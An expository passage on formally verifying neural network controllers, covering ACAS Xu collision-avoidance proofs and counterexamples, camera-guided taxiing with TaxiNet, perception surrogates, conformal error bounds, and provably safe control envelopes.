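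In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Katz and colleagues decided afterwards that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating the previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real error, in which the network's output did not match the table. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that Reluplex does not strictly guarantee soundness because it uses floating-point arithmetic, although it monitors its rounding errors.

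Boniol and colleagues later tested the same properties on the tables, and four failed for at least one previous advisory. They ask whether the table or the property should count as correct when the two disagree. These failures conflict with the Reluplex results less than they seem to. Properties 5 and 7 fail only after previous advisories that their original versions did not cover. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the compressed tables do not contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested modified versions.

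Property 3 is typical of the ten. In full, it requires that "clear of conflict" never has the best score when

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so that it is flying almost directly towards the own aircraft, and
- the own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

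The proof of Property 3 covers infinitely many situations, but in all of them the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the own aircraft about 22 feet to the side. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Property 3 is a reasonable check that the network doesn't give absurd advice, but it doesn't make any aircraft safer.

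### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Even a property that applied much earlier in the encounter would cover only a single run of one network. Property 3 allows any of the four turns, so a system could advise left now and right a second later without violating it. Each advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. After "weak right", a different network runs, and a proof about the previous one doesn't apply to it because its weights are different.

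The effect of an advisory also depends on the aircraft's speed. In 20 seconds of a strong turn, an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second moves about 9,500 feet to the side, and one flying at 100 feet per second moves about 950. The equations for this motion are simple, but they are not part of the network, so Reluplex does not analyse them. Katz and colleagues did not establish that following the advisories avoids collisions, and left this to future work.

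### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took up that question under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft begins every advised turn at once and follows it exactly, so sensor noise or a slow pilot cannot explain a failure. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each encounter begins outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles. They looked for encounters that end in a near mid-air collision ("collision" from here on), checking the distance between the aircraft once a second.

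They began by quantising the system, which means rounding the inputs before they reach the network. In the first attempt they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. All situations in the same grid cell then produce the same advisory, which a single run of the network can determine. The method does not need to analyse the network's layers, and it works for any type of network with few enough inputs.

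The search runs backwards because the set of collisions is small. Four squares of 500 feet cover the circle around the intruder, while the system's whole range contains about 46,000 such squares. The own speed has 11 cells, the intruder's speed 12 and the own heading 240. There are also five possible previous advisories and two types of vertical motion: either both aircraft stay at the same altitude, or their vertical separation shrinks so that τ falls by one second every second. The product, 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2, is 1,267,200 partitions. For each one, the program does the following:

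1. It goes back one second. The previous advisory fixes the turn rate, so the program can calculate where the aircraft must have been.
2. It runs the networks on every cell in that earlier region and keeps only the cells where a network would really have given that advisory.
3. It repeats both steps from the cells it has kept. If none remain, no encounter leads to this collision. If a cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the program has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

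For example, suppose the own aircraft is flying north at 200 feet per second when it collides with an intruder flying east at 1,000 feet per second, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". One second earlier, the two aircraft were 1,020 feet apart. If every network that could have been running at that point would have advised a turn, the collision cannot happen this way, and the program discards this case.

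Rounding can change an advisory, so a path in the quantised system may not exist in the original. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path forwards with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the quantised system is safe or finds a collision in the original.

### Collisions in ideal conditions

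It found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute.

In the most worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind the own aircraft, which is flying at 114 feet per second. The own aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and the published starting positions imply that the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. When the distance between them falls to about 54,500 feet, the system advises a weak right turn. Over the next 54 seconds, it turns the own aircraft almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the recorded distance at the end is 254 feet.

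None of the ten Reluplex properties applies at any moment of this encounter. Most require other speeds, and the rest concern a different relative heading or a large vertical separation. Correct proofs of all ten properties would therefore not prevent the system from causing this collision.

In the tail-chase, the own aircraft flies at about 68 knots and the intruder at about 650, roughly the speed of sound. These speeds are extreme, but Bak and Tran also found a collision at ordinary speeds for a small drone and a turboprop, with the own aircraft at about 66 knots and the intruder at about 230. A few seconds before that collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder passes directly behind the own aircraft and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite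 ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

### A proof for fast aircraft

In many of the collisions, the own aircraft was flying slowly, which suggested that the system might be safe at higher speeds. Bak and Tran limited the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. The program checked 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves that, within that speed range, the closed-loop system avoids collisions with intruders flying at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second and approaching from any angle.

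The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and a finer search found a collision in the original system at an own speed of 964.1 feet per second. In this encounter, the aircraft start with 75 seconds until they lose vertical separation. Their final distance is 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot limit for a collision. In level flight, the quantised system was safe in this speed range too.

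The proof has limited practical value because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, well above the cruising speed of an airliner, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. Bak and Tran did obtain a proof at more typical speeds, but only for an own aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. That proof took 61 seconds.

Both proofs apply to the quantised system. The original networks could give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell, and the analysis would miss it. A developer can avoid this problem by adding the rounding step to the aircraft's software, so that the aircraft runs the system that was analysed. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make regulatory approval easier, since the network would then behave like a large lookup table, though performance would probably be slightly worse.

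The favourable assumptions also limit a proof more than a counterexample. A collision found with perfect sensors is strong evidence that the system is unsafe, but a proof that assumes perfect sensors may not hold for real ones, which are worse. The method checks for collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft on opposite courses can approach each other at over 2,000 feet per second, fast enough to cross the 1,000-foot circle between two checks. Because the search covers every starting distance, it probably includes, for most such encounters, a similar one that a check would catch, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. Bak and Tran expect that their method could be extended to continuous time.

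### What random simulation finds

Ordinary testing could have missed some of these collisions. Bak and Tran drew 1.5 million random encounters from the whole operating range, under the same ideal assumptions, and repeated this 100 times. In level flight, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, so a tester who ran only one such batch would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no collisions.

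Simulation also gave a misleading picture of which speeds are dangerous. In 150 million simulated level encounters, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. When vertical separation was shrinking, the fastest own aircraft in a collision flew at 343 feet per second in simulation and 964.1 in the search. A developer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that a minimum speed of 500 feet per second would prevent these collisions.

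The original evaluation also used 1.5 million encounters, but with sensor noise and with manoeuvres drawn from models of real traffic. For the single large network, Julian and colleagues reported a collision rate that implies about 190 collisions, fewer than with the table. The designers therefore knew that collisions could happen, but could not tell from these figures whether noise, a manoeuvring intruder or the advice itself caused them. Bak and Tran point out that comparing collision rates can also hide collisions that the system causes, because a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes ten still looks like a clear improvement.

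### What the collisions refute

Bak and Tran showed that the 45 networks do not keep an aircraft safe throughout their operating range, even in ideal conditions. This result does not contradict any of the Reluplex proofs, which concern a different claim.

The operational ACAS Xu uses the tables, so Bak and Tran did not show that it is unsafe. It is also unclear whether compression caused the collisions, because they don't report replaying the encounters with the table, which might fail in some of them too. In one of their examples, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the slow aircraft it is guiding still can't get clear. They suggest a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory, either of which would change the design as well as the networks. The jump in the angle looks more like a problem with the networks, since a table can store suitable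 scores on both sides of it.

The results also do not give the probability of a collision in service, because the simulations treat every speed and direction as equally likely, and real traffic is very different. An authority might reasonably accept a system that fails in a few very rare encounters if it prevents many more collisions. But it would have to base that decision on evidence about risk, since the claim that the system is safe in every encounter is false.

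### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Most work on these networks still concerns single runs. Ladner and colleagues include them in the 2026 verification competition as an open-loop benchmark. The competition limits each benchmark to six hours in total, whereas Reluplex needed about 110 hours in 2017 for its 41 proofs of property 1. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate guaranteed bounds on the probability that a network satisfies such a property when its inputs are noisy, again for single runs.

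Closed-loop proofs are harder because errors build up. A common method calculates a set that contains every position the aircraft could reach after one second, then uses that set as the starting point for the next second. Each set is usually slightly too large, and the excess accumulates, so after a minute the set may include collisions that cannot happen. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer used a related forward method to prove safety for Horizontal CAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu. They allowed for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran did not, but they fixed the speeds of both aircraft. The analysis took 227 hours of processor time.

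In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to keep the sets small by analysing all the time steps together. Their program, CLIPPER, copies the network and the equations of motion once for each step and joins the copies into one graph. It then applies the linear bounds and branch-and-bound search that verifiers use for a single network. When the bounds are too loose, it can split on either the state of a ReLU or the range of a physical quantity such as a position. Because the bounds are formulas in the starting values, CLIPPER can track how a position at one step depends on an earlier one.

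Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they call scalability the central obstacle because current tools can't handle the network sizes and complicated motion of practical systems. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for collision avoidance, citing a comparison of methods in which no tool was both complete and scalable. They prefer to correct a network's known errors with a lookup table.

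These closed-loop tools also prove safety only for a limited number of steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removes this limit for a vertical collision avoidance system with intruders in level flight. It does so by checking the network against a set of actions that an earlier proof had shown to be safe.

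## Camera-guided taxiing: from perception errors to the path of the aircraft

An aircraft that steers by camera is harder to analyse than one that follows the collision avoidance networks, because its network takes an image as input instead of five numbers.

TaxiNet is an experimental network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It has 24 layers, five of them convolutional. From each picture it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to that line in degrees. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give two safety requirements from an industrial partner: the aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, and its angle must never exceed 35 degrees. (The Cessna benchmark from the first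 section is similar, but its network is much smaller and its limit is 10 metres.)

Both requirements concern the aircraft's path, so a proof has to connect each position with the pictures that the camera might take there.

### Why no formula describes the pictures

A verifier needs a precisely defined set of inputs. "Every picture taken 3 metres to the right of the centre line" does not define one, because the picture also depends on the light, the weather, tyre marks and whatever else is in view. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) make the same point in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* about a car 5 metres ahead, whose appearance and surroundings can vary without any clear limit.

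Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, compute bounds on the picture from the position of the camera. Including every possible picture instead would not help, because almost none of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible pictures of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 grey levels look like a runway, and some show the view from the opposite side. Small l∞ or l2 balls around real photographs would leave out most real disturbances.

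Geometry can provide a formula when the scene is simple enough. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, calculate the black-and-white image of a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a taxiway marking, from the equations of an ideal camera. They use this to train networks with a proven limit on the error in the camera's estimated position and angle. The limit holds only if

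- the camera stays within a stated range of positions and angles,
- the whole marking is visible,
- clearly different camera positions never give the same image, and
- the real image differs from the calculated one by no more than a stated amount of pixel noise.

Worn paint or a patch of snow could violate the last condition. The method also needs a marking with a known shape, whereas TaxiNet can use anything in the photograph.

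### How errors build up in the loop

Suppose someone has nevertheless found a limit on the perception error in each frame. Let e(t) be the distance between the aircraft's actual path and the path it would follow with perfect perception. If a new error adds at most d in each step, and the loop multiplies the existing deviation by at most a, then

e(t+1) ≤ a·e(t) + d.

Starting from zero, the deviation after n steps is at most

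d(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = d(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1).

With d = 0.1 and a = 1.1, this bound is 1.6 after 10 steps and 16.4 after 30. With the same d and a = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, no matter how long the run is. A certificate for the network can limit d, but a depends on the steering and the motion of the aircraft, so the same certified network could be safe with one controller and unsafe with another.

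The Cessna's steering formula, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, corrects deviations, so it belongs with the second case. If the network always reports a position half a metre too far to the right, the aircraft settles half a metre to the left of the centre line, where the reported position is zero and so is the steering. A constant error of 5 degrees in the reported angle leaves the aircraft about 3 metres from the centre line, because the steering is zero only when 0.74p cancels 0.44 × 5.

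A stable loop does not help if small changes to the image cause large errors in the estimates. In a simulation of a similar aircraft, *GUARDIAN* (2026) searched for harmful changes to the observations, limited in size to 0.021. Without a safety filter, these changes could drive the aircraft outside its permitted area.

### Working out what the network must get right

Păsăreanu and colleagues start from the other end. Instead of modelling the camera, they calculate which estimates the rest of the system can tolerate.

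They divide the system into two parts. M₁ is the controller and the moving aircraft, which are fairly easy to model, and M₂ is the camera and TaxiNet. They then apply the assume-guarantee rule:

1. M₁ keeps the aircraft within its limits whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together keep the aircraft within its limits.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption A, which M₂ satisfies if and only if the whole system is safe, so A doesn't exclude any network that would work. If A instead required every estimate to be exact, the first premise would be easy to prove but the second would be false.

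The computation needs a finite model. The coarsest version divides the distance into three intervals (left, centre and right), with boundaries 2.7 metres on either side of the centre line, and the angle into three, with boundaries at about 11.67 degrees on either side, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right, and the model specifies where each command takes the aircraft. With perfect estimates, the aircraft in the model always stays within the limits. The program then allows every possible estimate in every situation and works backwards from the violations to find the estimates that lead to them. It removes those estimates, and the ones that remain in each situation form the assumption.

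#### One requirement, worked through

Take an aircraft between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line, pointing between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. In the model, going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning right breaks the angle limit. Only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- centre, pointing right
- right of centre, pointing straight ahead
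- right of centre, pointing right

TaxiNet must therefore give one of these three estimates for every picture taken in that situation. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this a local specification because a developer can test it on individual labelled pictures. A network that meets all the local specifications satisfies the weakest assumption.

If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right and points 20 degrees to the right, an estimate of 1 metre and 20 degrees is acceptable, although it is wrong by 4 metres. If the true values are 3 metres and 12 degrees, an estimate of 2.5 metres and 11 degrees is not acceptable, because it makes the controller steer straight ahead. A certificate that limits the error to half a metre and one degree would allow the second estimate but not the first.

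The published error rates for one version of TaxiNet, measured on 11,108 pictures, show how much this tolerance matters. If errors in distance and angle are independent, as these rates assume, both estimates fall in the correct interval only 31% of the time, but they meet the local specification 74% of the time. They still violate it 26% of the time, which is far too often for a safe aircraft.

#### From assumption to monitor

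The assumption is much smaller than the model the program derives it from. With three distance intervals, the assumption has 7 states, while the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99. With 101 intervals, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove the second premise for a real camera and a network of this size. Instead, they check the assumption at run time with a monitor that stops the system as soon as TaxiNet gives an estimate that violates it.

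In the model, the monitor can calculate the aircraft's true position without observing it. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft goes from its known starting point. The small monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of distance and angle that the aircraft can reach. In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning and raises an alarm when an estimate would produce a dangerous command.

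A probabilistic analysis confirmed that the model with the monitor never breaks either limit. It also showed that the chance of an alarm tends to 1 as the run gets longer, as expected when each step carries some risk of an alarm, and that it does so more slowly when the network is more accurate.

The published error rates imply that about 8% of runs will have an alarm within the first two estimates. Each alarm ends autonomous taxiing, and a fallback takes over.

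This approach assumes nothing about the camera or the scene. As long as the model of the aircraft is right, even an attacker who controlled every pixel could only trigger alarms. If the model is wrong, the guarantee fails without warning. For example, a gust of wind that pushes the aircraft sideways also makes the monitor's position estimate wrong, and the monitor has no independent measurement to correct it.

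The coarse grid is a further weakness. In the model, a left turn keeps every aircraft in the situation above from crossing the 8-metre line. But a real aircraft 7.9 metres to the right, heading 34 degrees outwards at 5 metres per second, crosses that line in less than a twentieth of a second, whatever the command. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the distance into five intervals for the same network, and Păsăreanu and colleagues tried up to 101. Finer intervals reduce the problem, but someone still has to prove that the model includes everything the real aircraft can do.

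### Replacing the camera with an image generator

A perception surrogate is a learned image generator that replaces the camera and the scene during a proof. For the Cessna benchmark, Katz and colleagues trained one on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures, all from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from the simulator's.

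The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its angle, and two numbers for everything else that changes, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. As in the benchmark with slanted digits, the generator and the network that processes its output form one network, which a verifier can analyse over ranges of the four inputs.

Katz and colleagues divided the positions and angles into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the lowest and highest steering angle that any generated picture could cause, and they used the equations of motion to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. They started with every position on the runway and every angle up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre line and stayed there. Some starting cells remained undecided, mostly those near the runway's edge with the aircraft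 pointing outwards, probably because it has no time to turn.

#### Pictures that the generator cannot produce

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. One generator that Katz and colleagues tried produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line. A proof with that generator would have left out every picture of a dash, and the verifier's result would not have revealed the gap. They found the gap by measuring the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one, and used a better generator. They also restricted the two extra numbers to a narrower range because extreme values produced distorted pictures.

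These measurements can reveal flaws in a generator, but they cannot prove that it covers every image the camera might capture. The training images come from the simulator, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. If the generator never produces an image of a wet runway, the proof does not cover taxiing on one.

A robustness certificate could close part of this gap. Suppose every real picture lies within a distance r of a generated picture for the same position, and a verifier proves that no change of up to r moves the position estimate by more than 0.3 metres. The closed-loop proof then only has to allow for an extra error of 0.3 metres in each frame. The verifier's proof would be easier to obtain than support for the first condition, which is a claim about all future pictures. Katz and colleagues mention combining their method with noise as future work.

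#### Tighter proofs for taxiing

Cai and colleagues kept the generator but made the analysis more exact. The earlier method, like interval bounds, combined extreme values of the steering angle and the position that could not occur together. It also rounded the result up to whole cells after every step, which added positions the aircraft could not reach.

They avoided the first error by tracking how the steering depends on the position, and reduced the second by analysing two control steps together before rounding. The final reachable set shrank from 661 cells with the earlier method to 383 with one step at a time and 240 with two. Each cell covers about 17 centimetres of position and half a degree of heading. All three versions show the aircraft ending up near the centre line, so the improvement matters mainly in harder cases where the looser set would touch the runway's edge. They did not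 go beyond two steps for taxiing because each step adds another copy of both networks and two more inputs.

None of this makes the generated pictures more realistic. Akinwande and colleagues addressed this with a world model, here a generator trained to reproduce the simulator's picture for a given position and conditions. Unlike the two extra numbers in the GAN, its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of values describes a known range of conditions. On taxiing pictures not used in its training, the largest world model had a typical pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the earlier generators. Akinwande and colleagues did not verify the taxiing aircraft with it, so the most faithful surrogate for this benchmark has no closed-loop proof yet.

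### Surrogates for emergency braking

The same two groups also studied a car that has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. A network uses camera pictures to estimate the distance to the obstacle 20 times a second, and a controller chooses how hard to brake. The analysis divides the combinations of starting distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells.

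Rounding up to whole cells is much more harmful here than in taxiing. A car almost 60 metres away and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds, but the analysis has to mark the whole neighbouring cell, which is 60 centimetres closer, as reachable. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the calculated set includes a collision. When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe for their greyscale system. Analysing two steps at a time proved 384 cells safe, and three steps proved 2,669.

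| Analysis | Pictures and surrogate | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | greyscale, GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | greyscale, same GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | colour, world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues decided every greyscale cell by combining several methods. The most productive one worked backwards from the collision and showed that the car could not reach it from its positions at an intermediate step. In the colour version, the program had so far analysed only three of the undecided cells.

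There are many unsafe cells, but the perception network does not cause most of them. At full braking, the simulated car slows at about 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A simple calculation with these figures suggests that no controller could have stopped the car in time in about nine out of ten unsafe cells.

The fully decided version, which uses a greyscale GAN, also has the least convincing pictures. The GAN scores 0.449 for similarity to simulator pictures, where 1 means identical, and Akinwande and colleagues note that it reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. Their colour world model scores 0.823. To make the colour proof feasible, they replaced the original perception network, which uses attention, with a convolutional one. Given ten GPU-hours for each network, the verifier proved 120 cells safe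 with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. However, the convolutional network was less accurate, misjudging distances by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the original.

Cai and colleagues found a similar conflict. When the car's controller acted less often, the car was easier to verify but slightly more dangerous. Reducing the controller's decisions from 20 to 5 a second cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%, because fewer steps meant less rounding, but the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%.

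All these guarantees hold for the surrogate, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it with the camera it replaces. They trained and tested on simulated images.

### Measuring the error instead

A perception contract gives, for each true position, a set of estimates that the network might produce, such as everything within half a metre of the truth, so no pictures have to be generated. The set has to be large enough to contain the network's actual estimates and small enough to allow a proof that the closed loop stays safe. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

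The safety proof is rigorous if the contract is true. Researchers use only recorded data to check whether the network and camera satisfy the contract. A contract derived from images taken in sunny weather may be false in the rain, in which case the proof no longer applies.

#### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction adds a probability to such a measurement. Suppose a developer has recorded 99 perception errors. The 95th smallest is a 95% bound for the next error. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, so that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling within the bound. The argument works for any network and any error distribution.

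*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies a taxiing aircraft whose perception network returns a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The aircraft may only use commands that are safe for every position in the set.

The probability applies to a single picture, so the chance of a bad estimate grows over a run. To guarantee 95% for a run of 16 pictures, the developer must limit each picture's chance of failure to 0.31%. That requires at least 319 calibration errors, and the resulting bound may be very loose.

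Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one observation in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They divide the possible positions into regions and record the largest perception error in each region during each run. Each region gets its own conformal bound on the error and a share of the permitted 5% failure probability. An ordinary reachability analysis then treats these bounds as worst cases. If the vehicle's motion is known exactly, the whole run stays within the reachable set it calculates with at least 95% probability.

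Separate regions help because perception is often much worse in some places than in others, and a single bound would have to cover the worst place. Geng and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blurred pictures and kept half for testing. With seven regions, the total width of the calculated sets was 4.360, compared with 5.508 for the best version of a method whose bounds depend on time. The error bounds held throughout 95.2% of the test runs, almost exactly the target. The analysis took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the other method.

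A 95% guarantee is weak for an aircraft because it allows one run in 20 to leave the calculated set, although leaving the set does not necessarily lead to an accident. Stronger guarantees need far more data. To reduce the permitted failure probability to one in 100,000 and divide it equally among seven regions, a developer would need about 700,000 calibration runs that visit each region. With fewer runs, the method gives no finite bound.

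#### When the calibration data no longer fit

The blur in the Mountain Car test was new to the perception network, but the calibration and test runs had the same blur. The test therefore does not show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish a change in the positions the aircraft visits from a change in the pictures at each position. A new controller may cause the first without the second. Suppose estimates are bad in 1% of pictures near the centre line and in 60% near the edge, and 95% of the calibration pictures come from near the centre. The overall rate is about 4%, within a 5% limit. If the aircraft spends half its time near the edge under a new controller, the rate rises to about 30%, although neither the network nor the weather has changed. A safety filter added after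 calibration can also cause such a shift, because it changes where the aircraft goes.

Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each true position, with a confidence interval for each rate. These intervals remain valid when the controller changes, but fog that makes the pictures at a given position harder to read could move the error rates outside them. The version of their method with a full guarantee is also too slow for their largest examples.

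Developers can check the system for fog or a different airport before putting it into use, if they have data from those conditions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first prove a minimum probability of safety that holds for all error rates within certain intervals. They then use labelled runs from the new environment to calculate the probability that its error rates lie within those intervals. The result is a confidence level for the safety probability, for example 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. If the new environment is very different, the 90% falls, which shows the developer that the old proof offers little support there. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on Mountain Car, where it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.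 The method does not cover conditions that arise after the last labelled run.

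## Building the guarantee around the network

The proofs for the taxiing aircraft had to cover the network, its input images and the aircraft's motion together. A developer can make the task easier by basing the guarantee on a small, simple part of the system, such as a formula, a table or a backup controller. The developer then has to prove much less about the network, and sometimes nothing.

### Proving the safe actions first

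A control envelope specifies which actions are safe in each situation, without choosing among them. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from an envelope proved safe for unlimited time, then prove that a network always chooses actions the envelope allows. They call the method VerSAILLE and illustrate it with adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another driving at a constant speed.

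Let p be the gap between the cars, w the speed at which it shrinks, and B the strongest possible braking. The following car needs a distance of w²/(2B) to stop closing in, so it can still avoid a collision as long as

p > w²/(2B).

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other acceleration only if this condition will still hold at the next decision, T seconds later. Suppose B is 5 metres per second squared, w is 15 metres per second and T is 0.1 seconds. The car then needs a gap of 22.5 metres. With a gap of 24.5 metres, it may keep its speed, because 23 metres will be left at the next decision. With a gap of 23.5 metres, only 22 metres would be left, so it has to brake, but half the full force is enough.

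The proof is by induction. The condition holds at the start, every permitted action preserves it until the next decision, and the cars cannot collide while it holds, so the proof covers trips of any length. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical motion, and does not involve the network.

A program then turns the envelope into a formula that determines whether the envelope permits a given acceleration at a given gap and closing speed. A verifier has to prove that the network's output satisfies this formula in every situation where the condition holds. This is an open-loop property, but together with the envelope proof it gives a closed-loop guarantee. The method avoids the growing sets of reachable positions that weaken other closed-loop proofs, because it never follows the car from one step to the next.

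The formula contains w², and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines, split the inputs into regions, and run an ordinary verifier on each region. An exact solver then checks any apparent counterexamples. This is fast because a ReLU network is linear within each counterexample region, so the solver handles two inputs instead of hundreds of neurons.

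For a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLUs, the analysis found unsafe actions in about 3% of the input space. In one simulated run, the car crashed after a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. The developers retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, only gaps below 0.08 at low speeds remained unproven, and an emergency brake can handle those. The final proof took about two minutes on a laptop processor. Of four closed-loop tools tried for comparison, only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove 0.009% of the same situations safe for a tenth of a second.

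These figures are unrealistic for a car. Maximum braking is 100, about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. The proof also assumes that the car in front never brakes and that the measured gap and speed are exact.

Verification can also reveal risks that testing misses. A network that steered a simulated airship around obstacles did not crash in 30,000 steps of testing, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The failures require particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the tests almost never produced.

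### Unsafe regions in vertical collision avoidance

The same method works for networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, because an earlier proof had established an envelope for such advisories. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks of 270 ReLUs each, one for each previous advisory. Their analysis covered intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, and times to a near mid-air collision of between 6 and 40 seconds.

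Only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact solver because the linear bounds alone left apparent counterexamples. For the other six networks, the program listed every unsafe region, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. Each region is a piece of the input space on which the network is linear, so the counts don't measure how much of the space is unsafe. In one example, the network changes the pilot's advice from a climb to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

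The two proofs cover only advisories that specify a manoeuvre or restriction, not "clear of conflict". A network that always output "clear of conflict" would therefore pass the check without ever issuing a warning. The guarantee also fails when the intruder climbs or descends, since a partial search of those cases found counterexamples for both networks.

A developer can still use a complete list of unsafe regions to retrain the network or to have a backup take over in those regions, as with the cruise control. A single counterexample would not be enough to do either.

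### Correcting a network with stored table entries

When the network only has to imitate a lookup table, the developer can instead run it on every entry and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. During operation, the system checks these stored answers before using the network. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built such "safety nets" for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance.

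| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks reproduce | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

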